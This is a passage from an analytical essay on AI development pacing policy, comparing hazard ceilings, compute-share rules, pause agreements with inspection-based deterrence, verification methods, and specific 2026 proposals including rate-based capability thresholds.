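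A regulator that doesn't know how productive safety research is can fix the hazard and leave the delay uncertain, or fix how companies divide their compute and leave the hazard uncertain. One version of the hazard ceiling delays development by 12 months at the central productivity estimate, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Gan compared the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Minimum shares of compute for safety and customers lowered the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of the ceiling ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise.

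A monthly ceiling can raise the risk because it lets a company stay just below the limit every month. Thirty months at Gan's ceiling would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, so a monthly ceiling, like a cap on each step, also needs a limit on the total.

### The objection that a pause leads to a larger jump

Compute keeps accumulating while developers wait, so critics of pauses worry that progress will be faster afterward. In Gan's scenario, research speed grows with the square root of compute, and it doubles over a year's pause. If a company pauses for a year at the start and then returns to its usual research share, the takeoff lasts about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months.

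Gan finds that this acceleration can even lower the risk, because a company that moves faster spends less time with each dangerous model. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while one that begins after month 12.8 raises it. But Gan assumes that each unit of capability is equally dangerous however fast the company gains it, which is doubtful if companies rely on testing between steps. A company with four times the compute could also use it all in one training run, which would add two doublings to its next step and increase the likely overshoot.

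The regulator can prevent the jump by limiting the steps that follow the pause. In Gan's scenario, if a company may use only 12.5 percent of its compute for capability research after a one-year pause, it returns to its original pace. After a two-year pause, the limit would have to be about 3 percent. The regulator could also cap the size of each training run. Either limit has to stay in force after the pause, when companies have more idle compute and more to gain from breaking the rule.

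*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines the same problem between two countries that have agreed to pause. The follower is six months behind and at the start would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, because most of its progress comes from copying, which slows as the gap closes. As both countries add compute, a secret program could catch up sooner, so each country has less time to discover cheating and respond.

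Suppose that inspectors find evidence of cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and that a country has *w* months to respond. The agreement deters cheating if

*m* ≥ ln((*B* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)) / *w*

Here *B* is what a country gains by advancing undetected, *C* is the value of cooperating, and *R* is the value of an open race. Gan's example uses assumed values of 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0, not estimates.

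| Months into the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of cooperating after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Once the last column falls below 1.0, which happens after 18.9 months in this example, a country would rather race than pay for the inspections. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out any agreement. If the follower also commits to matching the leader's safety research, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and the agreement can last 25.5 months.

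Deterrence is a weak standard when one violation could be catastrophic. At the start of the pause, the minimum level of inspection has only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret program in time. That is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a country that tried anyway would usually succeed.

### What verification requires

To cap steps after a pause, a regulator has to know how much compute a company has, how much of it goes into training, and what the rest is used for. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reviews how much of this is feasible. Inspectors can detect and count large amounts of compute, chip monitoring can verify limits on large training runs, and cloud providers can tell whether compute is being used for training or for serving customers. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is much harder, partly because good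 safety research can also make models more capable.

The AI Futures Project suggests addressing this difficulty by requiring companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used this compute to advance its models would then share the benefits with its competitors. The group would start with about 5 percent of compute, a share small enough that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25 percent if the system worked. Some secrecy would still be necessary, because companies would not use their best algorithms in experiments they had to publish in full.

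A company can also hide progress in its work for customers. It could have an outside firm generate training data and send it back, or it could train on its customers' conversations. The group would forbid both, and auditors with extensive internal access would check compliance. Verification between countries would be more intrusive. As Gan describes the group's plan for a pause between the United States and China, each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and training would take place only in audited facilities.

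### The proposals under discussion

Several people and groups called for slower AI development in 2026. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and the AI Futures Project published its proposals a week later. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that slower progress could give safety work another year or two. Members of Congress are considering the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a trigger based on the rate of progress, though the trigger would not slow anyone by itself.

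| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Existential risk, for example to 1 percent per company per month | Outside assessors with the access of employees |
| Amodei's essay, in Gan's version | Capability research during a pause | Auditors who can check what the freed compute does |
| The employees' letter | Nothing yet, since it asks for tools to set the pace | Not specified |
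| SAFE AI Act draft | The growth of capabilities, if the government decides to | Government evaluators inside companies |
| *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* | Triggers safeguards if progress is five times as fast as the past trend for three months | Auditors using benchmark scores |

**The 1 percent cap** comes closest to limiting risk itself, because a company could move faster if it showed that this was safe. The strongest objection is that nobody can measure a monthly risk of 1 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey on extreme risks from AI in which the 25th and 75th percentile answers differed by a factor of about 100. The AI Futures Project would use a weighted average of assessors' estimates. If one assessor estimates 0.1 percent and another 10 percent, an equally weighted average is about 5 percent, far over the cap. Without the second assessor, the estimate would be 0.1 percent,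 and the company would be well within it. Whoever chooses the assessors therefore largely decides the outcome, and the AI Futures Project itself warns of pressure from companies and misuse by governments.

The 1 percent cap is also very high. The group notes that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Three companies that each take a 1 percent risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40 percent after 17 months and 84 percent after five years. The group regards 1 percent as an example of what might be achievable while the United States stays ahead of China.

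A risk ceiling that binds only one country can backfire. In Gan's scenario, if a foreign rival keeps racing, a domestic ceiling raises the overall chance of a catastrophe from 80 percent to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff, so the rival catches up when both have their most dangerous models. A rule that limits capability research to 5 percent of compute and reserves 25 percent for safety lowers the chance to 41 percent, because it spreads the delay more evenly over the takeoff.

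The AI Futures Project would begin with simpler rules while assessors gained experience. The first would be a temporary pause. The next could require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, or could bar them from using models less than about nine months old for AI research. These rules are easier to check, but they limit speed even when speed is not dangerous.

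Amodei's essay mainly contributes a reason to expect delay to be useful. In Gan's summary, safety researchers can now achieve much more because they have better models. Gan applies this argument to a pause in which companies move their capability research compute into safety. He objects that higher productivity justifies optimism but doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on. If productivity turned out to be very low, the extra year would mostly add state hazard.

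Signers of the employees' letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This approach addresses the need for verification, and an agreement that included rivals would avoid the problem of a one-sided cap. But building the tools and reaching an agreement could take longer than the dangerous steps. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require American companies to slow down, with little preparation, and seek international rules afterward.

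**The SAFE AI Act.** The publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This is the proposal closest to Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, because officials could adjust the limit as they learned. The main objection is that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 32-fold in that time.

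Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the government's ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They argue that many policies can reduce risk without slowing progress much. A speed limit that officials hold in reserve would fit this approach, provided they could measure capabilities well enough to know when to use it. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI also calls for institutions that track how capabilities evolve, and says that democratic processes, not any one lab, should decide the pace of AI.

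**Rate-based thresholds.** *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* measures progress with Epoch AI's capabilities index. If a company's model scores *C*₁ on one date and a later model scores *C*₂ after *t* years, its rate of progress is

*r* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁)/*t*

The company crosses the threshold if *r* is at least five times its past trend over at least three months. The trend has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024. Otherwise steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline and might never trigger the rule.

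Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the worked example. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast, which is well below the threshold.

The multiple of five comes from OpenAI's threshold for automated AI research. It roughly matches Anthropic's threshold, which a company reaches by making two years of progress in one. Three months at five times the usual rate produce 15 months of progress, and nine more months at the usual rate bring the year's total to 24.

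One advantage of a rate-based threshold is that outsiders can calculate it from test scores. But companies could avoid crossing it by delaying a release, so auditors may need the scores of internal models. The scores also don't show whether progress sped up because of AI or because the company bought more compute, though faster progress may call for stronger safeguards either way.

The rule's most serious weakness is that it relies on past progress, so a company could make 15 months' worth before the rule took effect. At the earlier estimate of 42-fold growth in effective compute a year, that is more than a 100-fold increase, and a sixfold safety buffer would be gone in about five weeks. A threshold of twice the trend would detect an acceleration sooner, but Mythos Preview would already have triggered it.
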